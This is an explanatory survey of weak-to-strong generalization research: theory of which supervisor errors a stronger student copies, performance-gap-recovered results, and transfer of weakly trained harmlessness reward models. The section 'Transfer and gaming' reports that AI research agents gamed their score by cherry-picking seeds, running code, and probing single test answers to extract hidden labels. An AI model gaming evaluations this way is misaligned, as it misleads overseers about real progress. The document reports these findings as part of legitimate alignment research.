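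The set of possible students must still be convex. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the proof to KL divergence. It also notes that the set of linear functions is convex and that developers often tune only a model's last linear layer. But converting linear scores to probabilities breaks convexity, because the average of two such classifiers is generally not a classifier of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of many classifiers, for example 100, and prove that the resulting extra error approaches zero as the number of classifiers grows.

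### One set of data, two worlds

The misfit reliably indicates the student's gain in accuracy only if the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped their networks, giving the supervisor the better representation, the misfit instead matched the accuracy the student lost.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the exact formula for this case. Let $A$ be the student's floor, the error that remains even after training on unlimited correct labels. The student's error is then $A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$, and its gain over the supervisor is $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 - A$. Weak training therefore helps only if the error the student filters out, $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$, is larger than $A$.

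The supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine the student's. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisor's mean squared error is 5, split into parts of 4 and 1, and the student's floor is 2. The student's error is $2 + 1 = 3$ if it can represent only the small part, and $2 + 4 = 6$ if it can represent only the large one. A developer who picks the most accurate supervisor may therefore pick the wrong one. A rater with 10 units of error that the student filters out and 0.1 that it inherits is far less accurate than a rater with 0.1 units that it filters out and 1 that it inherits, but is a better teacher for that student.

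Li and Cai's main example shows that you can't even tell from unlabeled data whether weak training helps. It uses three independent quantities $u$, $z$ and $v$, each +1 or −1, which can stand for politeness, links and strangers as before. The student again sees only $u$ and $z$. The rater's score is $2u + z + v$, so the student learns $2u + z$.

In one world, the harm comes from scams, so polite messages and messages from strangers are dangerous, and the true score is $\tfrac12 u + v$. In the other, it comes from bullying by acquaintances, and the true score is $-\tfrac12 u - v$.

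| | Scams | Bullying |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's error | $\tfrac32 u + z$ | $\tfrac52 u + z + 2v$ |
| Rater's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | $\tfrac32 u + z - v$ | $\tfrac52 u + z + v$ |
| Student's mean squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from weak training | −1 | 3 |

The student ignores strangers in both worlds. This throws away correct information in the scam world, where the rater is right about strangers, but it halves the error in the bullying world, where the rater is wrong about them by two points in every message. The task isn't hopeless in either world, because a student trained on correct labels would have an error of 1 in both.

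The messages, the rater's scores and the student's answers are identical in the two worlds, and so is the misfit, which is 1. Any procedure that uses only these data, including one that guesses at random, must be wrong about the sign of the gain at least half the time in one of the worlds. The opening section described the same limit with the swear-word rater, and here the missing information comes down to one number. Write $q$ for the rater's score minus the student's. Then

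$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2 \times (\text{average of } f q) .$$

Here $q$ is $v$, and the average of $fq$ is +1 for scams and −1 for bullying. We can compute the misfit from unlabeled data, but we need the true labels to compute the average.

An upper limit on the floor $A$ from some other source would help bound the gain, because the gain always lies within $2\sqrt{A \times \text{misfit}}$ of the misfit. If the misfit is more than four times $A$, the student must have improved. In the example, $A$ and the misfit are both 1, so the gain can be anywhere from −1 to 3, and the two worlds have the lowest and highest possible gains.

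A student that can represent the truth may still be badly wrong. If the true score were $\tfrac12 u$ or $-\tfrac12 u$, with nothing about strangers in it, the student would gain exactly 1 in both cases, but its error would be 3.25 in one and 7.25 in the other. The misfit measures how far the student has moved from the rater's errors, but not how many of them remain.

### An error that every supervisor makes

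Li and Cai add a supervisor whose score is $-2u + z - v$. This could be a rater who watches for bullying and so distrusts rude messages from acquaintances. Both raters count links as harmful, although links are harmless in both worlds.

The link term cancels, so the raters disagree by $4u + 2v$. They would disagree by the same amount if links really were harmful and both raters were right about them. For any two supervisors, $g_1 - g_2 = (f + e_1) - (f + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$, so comparing them removes both the truth $f$ and any error they share.

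Combining the raters still helps. A student trained on their plain average, $z$, has an error of 2.25 in both worlds, which is lower than the better rater's error in either. The best mixture gives the scam-watching rater a weight of 5/8 in the world of scams and 3/8 in the world of bullying, but unlabeled data can't show which weight is right. Even the best weight in each world leaves an error of 2. One unit comes from the student's inability to detect strangers, and the other from the raters' shared mistake about links, which no mixture with weights adding up to one can remove.

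A common way to judge raters without trusted labels is to count how often they agree, assuming their errors are unrelated. Li and Cai use a version of this assumption, that each supervisor's errors are unrelated to what the student learns from the others. They show that with at least three such supervisors, unlabeled data are enough to determine everything needed to choose the weights except one common scale factor. Even then, we don't know whether the student beats its supervisors. If the raters share a mistake, the assumption is generally false, and their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are.

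### What a few trusted labels can settle

The two-worlds example is missing only one number, which a small set of trusted labels can supply. The developer multiplies each message's trusted score by $q$ and averages the results. The rest of the gain comes from unlabeled data.

In the world of scams, if the trusted scores are exact, directly comparing the rater's and student's errors on the trusted messages takes about thirteen times as many trusted labels as the formula for the same precision. This more obvious test has a variance of 13 per message, against 1 for the formula. Most of that variance comes from the rater's and student's own scores, whose averages we already know from the unlabeled messages.

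With $m$ supervisors, choosing the best mixture means estimating at most $m - 1$ numbers, however many dimensions the student's representation has. Li and Cai prove that, with $n$ trusted labels, the expected error exceeds that of the best mixture by at most $b(m-1)/n$, where $b$ is an upper limit on the average squared trusted score for any kind of message. With five raters and the specialists' two hundred labels, this bound is 2% of $b$.

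The developer could ignore the raters and train the student on trusted labels alone. This works better once there are enough trusted labels, because even the best mixture of raters keeps some inherited error. Li and Cai estimate how many are needed in an idealized Gaussian setting. If the trusted labels have a noise variance of 1, the truth occupies about 100 effective dimensions of the representation, and the best mixture of five raters has an inherited error of 0.2, the weak labels stop being worthwhile at about 480 trusted labels.

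These results assume that the trusted labels are right on average for every kind of message. The labels must also cover the kinds that matter. If a type of threat makes up one message in a thousand, a random sample of two hundred messages has an 82% chance of containing none.

Li and Cai's theory covers squared error and a single linear learner whose settings don't change with the labels. Developers often retrain a whole network instead, which can change its representation so that it easily expresses an error it previously filtered out. The theory applies to that case only to the extent that a linear approximation holds. The experiments are all simulations. In one, supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student had a rank correlation of 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, but only 0.34 when errors were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors show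 the same gap.

### Errors the student learns first

How much of the supervisor's error a student copies also depends on how long it trains. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes linear students that learn by many small corrections. Such a student first learns the directions in which its representation varies most. It inherits all of the supervisor's error in those directions and strongly damps the error in the others. Stopping early can therefore prevent the student from copying mistakes it would pick up later, and in the paper's simulations the student was most accurate partway through training.

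Wu and colleagues also prove that a supervisor's blind spots harm the student even with unlimited data. Suppose sarcasm makes a message more harmful, and the student's representation captures sarcasm, but the rater never notices it. The rater's scores give sarcasm no weight, so the student learns to give it none. Because the student can represent this error, it copies the omission just as it would copy an active prejudice.

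The mix of unlabeled examples matters too. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* studies supervisors trained on unbalanced data, such as bird photographs in which 95% of the birds appear against their usual background. In the paper's theory, a student whose representation of the background shares nothing with the supervisor's can learn only the supervisor's average answer across backgrounds. That average is most accurate when the unlabeled examples have the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor's training data.

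Suppose unusual backgrounds make up 40% of the supervisor's training data, 10% of the unlabeled data and 50% of the test data. The part of the error due to backgrounds is then proportional to $(0.5-0.4)^2 = 0.01$ for the supervisor and $(0.1-0.4)^2 = 0.09$ for the student, nine times as much. If unusual backgrounds also made up 40% of the unlabeled data, this part of the student's error would be zero.

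Experiments on four image data sets fit this prediction. With a supervisor trained on lopsided data, students gained most clearly when the unlabeled data were equally lopsided. Their advantage shrank as the researchers balanced the unlabeled data, so balancing them without changing the supervisor doesn't always help. Retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels, raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

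### A taste for flattery

None of these papers tests honesty or harmlessness, but the theory has a consequence for both. Suppose the true quality of an answer is $h$, and $t$ is +1 if the answer flatters the user and −1 if it doesn't. A rater who likes flattery gives the score $h + \tfrac12 t$, plus an amount that depends on the rater's mood. The student sees only the answer, so it can't represent the mood. It filters out the mood's effect but keeps the bias toward flattery, learning $h + \tfrac12 t$.

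This student is more accurate than the rater but prefers flattery just as much. The misfit comes only from the rater's mood, so a large misfit would reflect a real improvement in accuracy but no progress on honesty. A language model has read a great deal of flattery and probably represents it well, along with other biases common in human writing, such as trust in a confident tone. It is most likely to filter out errors that depend on things absent from its input, such as the rater's mood or the length of the shift.

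A more capable student with a richer representation can get closer to the truth, which lowers the floor $A$, but it can also express more of the supervisor's mistakes. If it can express all of them, both misfit and gain are zero. Filtering out a human bias would require a representation that contains the value people care about but not the bias, and a language model is unlikely to have one.

Trusted labels could still remove the bias toward flattery. Suppose a more susceptible rater scores answers as $h + t$. The difference between the two raters' scores shows how flattering an answer is, but not whether both raters overrate flattering answers or those answers really are better. If the true score is $h$, the right mixture is twice the less susceptible rater's score minus the other's, which is allowed because Li and Cai's weights may be negative. The developer can check this by averaging the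 trusted score times $t$. If flattery is unrelated to quality, the average is 0 when flattery has no value and ½ when the less susceptible rater is right. With two hundred trusted scores and a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error is 0.07, easily small enough to tell the two apart. But if the specialists enjoy flattery as much as the less susceptible rater does, the average will be ½ even when flattery has no value, and the developer will keep the bias.

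## Small language models supervising larger ones

Researchers can use language models to test directly whether a student avoids repeating its supervisor's errors. Most later experiments follow the design that Burns and colleagues introduced in December 2023, in which a small model supervises a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

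The design relies on *fine-tuning*, which means training a pretrained model further on a particular task. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on trusted labels for half of a data set. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, and fine-tune a larger model on those weak labels. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on trusted labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could achieve with good labels.

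The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}} .$$

In a side experiment with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that named 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student was a linear probe on the representation of DINO, a network pretrained on images without labels. The student reached 60.7%, and the ceiling, set by the same probe trained on trusted labels, was 63.7%. The PGR is therefore $4.1/7.1$, or about 0.58. With a larger version of DINO, the student reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was $7.6/18.3$, or about 0.42. The second student was more accurate, but its PGR was lower because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was larger.

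### Preferences did worst

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task, with very different results:

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with plain fine-tuning | With larger students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes-or-no answers in 22 data sets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
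| Chess | The best first move in a puzzle | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to about 40% when the models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modeling | Which of two chatbot answers people preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. EleutherAI, an open research group, later found consistent gains on 21 language data sets with openly available models. But Burns and colleagues got their poorest results on the task closest to values, predicting which answer people prefer, and they list the reason as an open question. One possibility is that a preference mixes accuracy, tone, length and other things, so the pretrained model has no single concept that matches it.

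Four of the 22 language data sets come from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments such as whether an excuse is valid. The paper's results omit the names of the data sets, so they don't show how these four compared with the rest.

Unlabeled data did help with preferences. Before giving the student any weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, ignoring which answers people had preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. They caution that some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may have contained hints about quality.

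For preferences, the evidence counts against the idea that pretraining alone makes the right answer the easiest fit to weak labels. The improvement from extra text suggests that part of the problem was *salience*, meaning how prominently the model represents a feature.

### Letting the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning rewards a student for copying its supervisor's mistakes, and the students copied some of them. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Using trusted labels to stop training at the best moment would have made the PGR on language tasks about 15 points higher than at the end of training. The researchers point out that this would be cheating, since the method is meant for cases without trusted labels.

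Their *confidence loss* gives the student some credit for its own opinion. It replaces each weak label with a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{weak label} + \alpha\times\text{student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1} .$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor assigns a message a 30% chance of being harmful, while the student assigns it 90%. The student's answer rounds to 1, so at $\alpha = 0.75$ the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$. Training on the weak label alone would pull the student toward 0.3 and reverse its answer.

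The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, and in a few cases they agreed with the trusted labels more often than with the weak labels they had trained on. The loss slightly hurt small students. EleutherAI tried several changes to the training method, with mostly negative results. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

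The confidence loss is a form of compatibility, because it penalizes rules that leave many examples close to the boundary. It therefore helps when the student's confident answers tend to be right, but it entrenches confident mistakes. It also uses outside knowledge about the labels, because the rounding threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This suits these data sets, which Burns and colleagues had balanced. In their early tests, related confidence losses failed when one class was much rarer than the other, and harmful messages are usually much rarer than harmless ones.

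Another method, based on the expansion theorems, did worse. Burns and colleagues had the student reword each input and penalized it for answering the two versions differently, but this didn't improve results on the language data sets they tried. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because consistency can correct an error only if the rewording changes the supervisor's answer.

### When copying is easy

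Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This looks encouraging but may not carry over to human supervisors, because human mistakes are common in the text that large models learn from, while a small model's mistakes are probably unfamiliar to them.

Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to the end of each prompt, in words such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match every weak label by repeating it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed real gains.

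This is strong evidence that the earlier success depended on which errors the student could copy. A language model that can predict what a typical rater would say is more like the student in the second experiment than the student in the first.

### What pretraining contributes

The learner sees most of the unlabeled data during pretraining, before the supervisor has labeled anything. Pretraining builds a representation that contains many distinctions, and the weak labels then select one of them. In the image experiment, for example, DINO was pretrained without object labels, yet a probe trained on its representation with AlexNet's labels classified objects more accurately than AlexNet did.

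Fine-tuning on weak labels can also make the true concept easier to read from the student's representation. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the student on weak labels before training a linear probe on correct ones, the probe's average accuracy on a group of language tasks rose from 72% to 78%, even though the student's own answers were less accurate.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a simple mathematical model of this process. Each input is a point in $d$ dimensions, drawn from a cloud stretched in one direction. The true answer depends only on how far the input lies along some direction $v_*$. They model pretraining as finding the direction in which the unlabeled data vary most, which leaves open which end means "yes". Training on the weak labels settles this and then adjusts the direction.

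Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between that direction and $v_*$ is typically about 0.01, so the student has almost no information about $v_*$. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that training from such a start makes almost no progress, even on correct labels, if the concept is hard enough and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the dimension $d$.

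With pretraining, the student can start inside a region around the truth where training helps. If $D$ is its distance from $v_*$, the pull toward the truth is at least

$$\mu D^2 - \phi D ,$$

where $\mu$ describes how steeply the error rises away from the truth and $\phi$ limits the supervisor's bias. The pull is certain to point the right way as long as $D$ is above $\phi/\mu$. Closer in, the supervisor's bias can take over.

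The guarantee is narrow because the region reaches only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth in the paper's worked cases. The proof therefore assumes that pretraining has already found the right direction almost exactly. If the supervisor's own direction lies outside the region, the student is expected to end up closer to the truth than the supervisor. If it lies inside, the supervisor is within $\phi/\mu$ of the truth by the formula above, but the theorem's upper bound on the student's typical distance is at least $\sqrt{2}\,\phi/\mu$, so improvement isn't guaranteed. In simulations the useful region was much wider, at around 50 degrees.

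Yao and colleagues also ran experiments on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They took snapshots of two language models at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and trained each snapshot on labels from a smaller model. The earliest snapshots failed to beat this supervisor, but later ones did, and the gains then leveled off.

Students did better when a linear probe could already separate preferred from rejected answers. Over the first 50 snapshots of Pythia, probe accuracy accounted for 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy on harmlessness and 66% on helpfulness. For OLMo, the figures were 56% and 44%. But Yao and colleagues report accuracy for students that were themselves linear classifiers on a frozen representation, so some of this correlation is unsurprising. The experiment supports the idea that pretraining gives a model a usable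 representation of these preferences. It does not show whether a student would correct human biases, because the supervisors were small models trained on trusted labels.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a reward that is a sum of parts, one for each task, where each part depends on a single direction. Pretraining gives the student a small subspace that contains the direction for the task, but doesn't identify the direction itself. They prove that the student can find the direction from about $s^{3/2}$ weak labels, where $s$ is the dimension of the subspace. If $s$ is 100, that is about 1,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, even if the inputs have 10,000 dimensions.

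Here the student learns efficiently, and the proof shows the student also keeps what it knew about other tasks. But the theorem assumes a supervisor that is nearly aligned with the true direction, and it doesn't let the student's alignment error fall below the supervisor's. The theorem explains how weak labels can draw out knowledge, not how a student corrects its supervisor. The experiments use only synthetic data.

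A student can surpass its supervisor without pretraining. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student starts from zero and stops training early, so it learns the supervisor's simpler patterns and very little of the rest. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor. This student sees a limited number of weak labels, so it can't reproduce the supervisor exactly. Both mechanisms limit which errors the student can copy. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but argue that pretraining makes the effect reliable in large language models.

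### Nine agents looking for a better method

In 2026, Anthropic had its own models work on the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The whole search cost about $18,000.

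One of their methods, which scored 0.93, uses the fact that swapping the order of two answers doesn't change which is better. If a student gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, it should give A the same chance when A comes second. The method scores consistency as 1 minus the difference between the two chances. A student that gives A 90% and then 80% scores 0.9, while one that gives 90% to whichever answer comes first scores 0.2.

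The method starts with *contrast-consistent search*, which looks for a direction in the representation that gives opposite answers to swapped pairs. The weak labels determine which end of the direction means "better". The student then trains mostly on examples where this direction and the weak label agree. Finally, without using labels, the method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves them in directions that make its answers more confident and consistent.

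All of this is compatibility again, and the wrong preference can also be compatible. A preference for longer or more flattering answers stays consistent when the order of the two answers is swapped, because the longer answer is still longer when it comes second. Only the weak labels, or what is already salient to the student, can favor quality over length.

The other method, which scored 0.78, treats the untrained student as a second witness. It asks the base model which answer is better, using several prompts and both orders. It also estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example, and then combines the two opinions by Bayes' rule. Suppose the base model gives A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B on a kind of example where it is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that A is better is

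$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73 ,$$

so the method overrules the weak label. It trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the student's answers to improve its estimates, and repeats. As in co-training, this works to the extent that the two witnesses make different mistakes.

### Transfer and gaming

Some of the discovered methods also worked on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied on the student's judgments before training, which were much poorer for code.

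They then tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, with Anthropic's production data on helpfulness. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, within the noise. The base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the base model had given A only a 55% chance, the result would have been 0.45 and the supervisor's label would have been kept.

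Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-word choice between A and B. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. Anthropic calls the method they tested the agents' most effective in its summary, but it scored 0.78 on the original task, well below the best result, so a better method may still transfer. Whether large models have a strong enough preference signal remains an open question.

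The agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed the answer to a single test example, resubmitted, and used the change in PGR to tell which answer was correct.

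Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But a milder version of the problem remains, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. Although they never saw the trusted labels, every score contained information about them. The 0.97 is the best result of a search guided by those scores. The 0.94 on mathematics is therefore reassuring, because the agents had developed the method on another task.

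### Choosing which labels to trust

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) keep the training method fixed and remove unreliable weak labels. They train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether its answer is right. Training this network requires trusted labels, but they can come from a different data set. A network trained on one large multiple-choice exam filtered the labels for five other question sets, and 98% of those it kept were correct.

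With a supervisor that scored 43.1% on those questions, the largest student reached 80.9%, almost the 81.2% it reached with trusted labels. Filters transferred poorly when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't test preferences. The approach is also hard to apply to human raters, because nobody can record their internal activations. A developer would have to predict a rater's mistakes from the message and the label alone.

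### What the score can show

PGR can be high even when the student has learned nothing from the weak labels. In the same experiment, the largest student scored 73.8% before any training, compared with the supervisor's 43.1%, which already gives a PGR of 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student. On their scale, ordinary weak labels recovered 12% of the possible gain and filtered ones 96%, whereas the corresponding PGRs are 0.83 and 0.99.

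A student can also exceed the ceiling. In chess, a supervisor that solved 6.9% of puzzles trained a student that solved 44.1%, while a student trained on trusted labels for randomly chosen puzzles solved 39.9%, which gives a PGR of 1.13. When the researchers put trusted labels on the filtered puzzles, the student solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from choosing better puzzles.

For preferences, the trusted labels are usually human choices, so a student with a PGR of 1 may have learned people's taste for flattery. A student with a high PGR can also make systematic errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 600 of 1,000 comparisons, the ceiling model on 900 and the student on 870. The PGR is 0.9, but the student's 30 extra mistakes could all fall among 50 comparisons where the worse answer flatters the user.

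Nobody can calculate PGR without trusted labels, because all three accuracies depend on them. Developers can only measure it on tasks with known answers and then rely on the method working elsewhere. To avoid tuning their methods to the test, Burns and colleagues held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until late in the project. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests a weakly trained reward model on preferences from a different source. Neither check covers tasks that people can't judge, where the supervisor's errors may be of a different kind.

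A small set of trusted labels allows a rough check. If the chat service's specialists label 200 messages and the student gets 80% of them right, the standard error is about 2.8 points, which is small enough to detect a large improvement over the tired rater. But if the rater and the ceiling are ten points apart, an error of 2.8 points amounts to 0.28 in PGR. Two hundred labels are probably also too few to train a good ceiling model.

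## Weak labels for helpfulness, harmlessness and fairness

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests whether reward models trained on weak labels learn a value, such as harmlessness, or only how one group of raters marks answers. Each student learns from the weak labels in one dataset and then judges answers from other datasets meant to capture the same value. A student that has learned only the raters' habits should do worse on data from another group.

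### Home and away

The harmlessness datasets were Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, and the helpfulness datasets were Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. Every example is a prompt with two answers and a record of which is better. As in Burns and colleagues' design, a small model supervised a larger one. The Llama supervisor had 1 billion parameters and the Qwen supervisor had 1.7 billion, and each supervised an 8-billion-parameter model from its own family.

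In plain words, the three measures are a home gain, an away gain and a net score. The home gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on new examples from the training dataset. The away gain is the same difference on another dataset. The net score is the away gain minus any amount by which the student is less accurate than its supervisor at home. One method, SEAM, shows why the net score matters. A Llama student trained with it on HelpSteer3 had an away gain of 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful, but at home it was 15.67 points less accurate than its supervisor, so its net score was −5.72.

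These are the results for Qwen students that simply trained on the weak harmlessness labels, with their gain over the supervisor in brackets:

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic | Tested on PKU | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 73.28% (+1.48) | 90.02% (+2.05) | 83.25% (+0.52) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.93% (+1.35) | 88.79% (+0.82) | 83.35% (+1.85) |
| RAIL | 69.28% (+1.53) | 92.96% (+1.72) | 88.80% (−0.51) |

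On harmlessness, most of the plain students' improvement over the supervisor carried over to other datasets. Across both model families, they gained an average of 1.8 points on the home dataset and 1.7 on the others, and none of the twelve gains on other datasets was negative. One student's gain fell from 1.48 points on the home dataset to 0.52 on RAIL, which the paper treats as a sign of weak transfer. But RAIL's test set has 973 comparisons, so 0.52 points is about five of them, and the same student gained more on PKU-SafeRLHF than on the home dataset.

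Students trained with the confidence loss, which gives weight to the student's own predictions, were less reliable. They scored below their supervisors in four of the twelve away tests on harmlessness. One Qwen student beat its supervisor on PKU-SafeRLHF but fell 0.39 percentage points behind on Anthropic's data. That gap is about nine comparisons out of 2,298 and may be noise, since accuracy varied by a similar amount between training runs.

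The same student had a PGR of 1,537.5% at home, which sounds like a triumph. Its supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and the student 89.20%, so

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{89.20 - 87.97}{88.05 - 87.97} = \frac{1.23}{0.08} \approx 15.4 .$$

The test set has 1,222 comparisons. The student got about fifteen more right than its supervisor, while the ceiling model got only one more right than the supervisor. Dividing by a gap of one comparison can turn a small change into a very large percentage.

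### One idea of harm or three

The bigger problem is that students can beat their supervisors on a new dataset and still do badly there. The student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored only 64.93% on Anthropic's comparisons. Weak labels are not the main cause, because Qwen models trained on trusted labels had the same trouble:

| Trained on trusted labels from | Tested on Anthropic | Tested on PKU | Tested on RAIL |
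|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.72% | 93.21% | 87.46% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.53% | 88.05% | 81.50% |
| RAIL | 69.58% | 95.34% | 91.98% |

If the three datasets followed unrelated policies, a model trained on one should score near 50% on the others, but all the scores are well above that. The most surprising result is in the PKU column, where the model trained on PKU's own labels did worst. If those labels reflected a separate idea of harm, training on them should have helped. The Llama models came out in the same order. Perhaps PKU's comparisons are easy for any model with a broad idea of harm, and its training labels are too noisy or too narrow for a model to learn one from them.

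The other two columns do show differences. On Anthropic's test, the model trained on PKU's labels was 8 points behind the one trained on Anthropic's, and on RAIL's test it was more than 10 points behind the one trained on RAIL's. The labels were made differently. Anthropic asked people which of two answers they preferred, PKU's labels compare a safer answer with a less safe one, and RAIL's combine several criteria for responsible AI. The prompts and answers differ too, and the researchers say their experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

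A shared shortcut could also explain some of the agreement. In all three harmlessness datasets, the preferred answer is usually not the longer one, perhaps because refusals are short. Always choosing the shorter answer could score up to 57% on Anthropic's data, 62% on PKU's and 66% on RAIL's. This shortcut could explain part of a score of 65%, but not scores above 90%.

The datasets most likely share one broad concept of harmlessness, and each adds its own policies for less obvious cases. This suggests that weak labels can elicit a concept the pretrained model already has, at least when the harm is clear. It is still unclear what happens where the policies differ, and a student can learn any one policy as easily as it can learn a supervisor's systematic error.

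### Holding the student near its starting point

To improve transfer, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* proposes *representation anchoring*. Fine-tuning on one dataset can pull a model's representation toward that dataset's peculiarities. Anchoring therefore keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalizes the student for moving away from it. If $h_t$ is the student's final-layer activation vector at word piece $t$ of an answer, and $h_t^0$ is the frozen copy's, training minimizes

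$$\text{loss on the weak labels} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t - h_t^0\|^2 ,$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer and $d$ is the number of activations in the vector. The penalty applies to both answers in each pair. Anchoring may also help the student keep filtering out errors that its original representation can't easily express.

Anchoring raised the away gain of a Llama student trained on UltraFeedback and tested on Anthropic Helpful from 0.60 to 4.41 points. Across both values and both model families, anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the three other methods. The results for harmlessness were more mixed. For the Qwen student trained on Anthropic's data, anchoring raised the gain on RAIL from 0.52 to 1.65 but lowered the gain on PKU-SafeRLHF from 2.05 to 0.66. Making the penalty strength $\lambda$ a hundred times larger generally lowered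 accuracy both at home and away.

The clearest failure was a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3. With anchoring, it slightly beat its supervisor on HelpSteer3 but did 2.61 points worse than the supervisor on Anthropic Helpful. A Qwen model of the same size trained on trusted HelpSteer3 labels also did worse than the small supervisor on Anthropic Helpful. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, so they may reflect quite different kinds of help.

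Averaged over both values, the plain students scored 6.37 points lower on other datasets than large models trained on those datasets' own trusted labels. Changing the dataset would have lowered scores by 5.22 points even with trusted labels, and the weak labels added only 1.15. Anchoring almost eliminated the loss from weak labels in this setting, reducing it to 0.23 points, but it couldn't remove the differences between datasets in what people should prefer.

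### Unsafe prompts and toxic text

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) tested harm more directly, with much smaller models. In its safety task, GPT-2 small labeled prompts as safe or unsafe for GPT-2 medium. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, which gives a PGR of 0.18. Combining the votes of several supervisors improved the labels slightly, and the student reached 0.754.

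The unsafe prompts came from two safety benchmarks, but ChatGPT wrote safe prompts to fill out the set. A model could therefore get some answers right by recognizing ChatGPT's style, using a cluster based on style instead of safety. The student could have made its small gain by filtering out some random errors, so the gain doesn't show that it learned a better concept of safety than its supervisor had.

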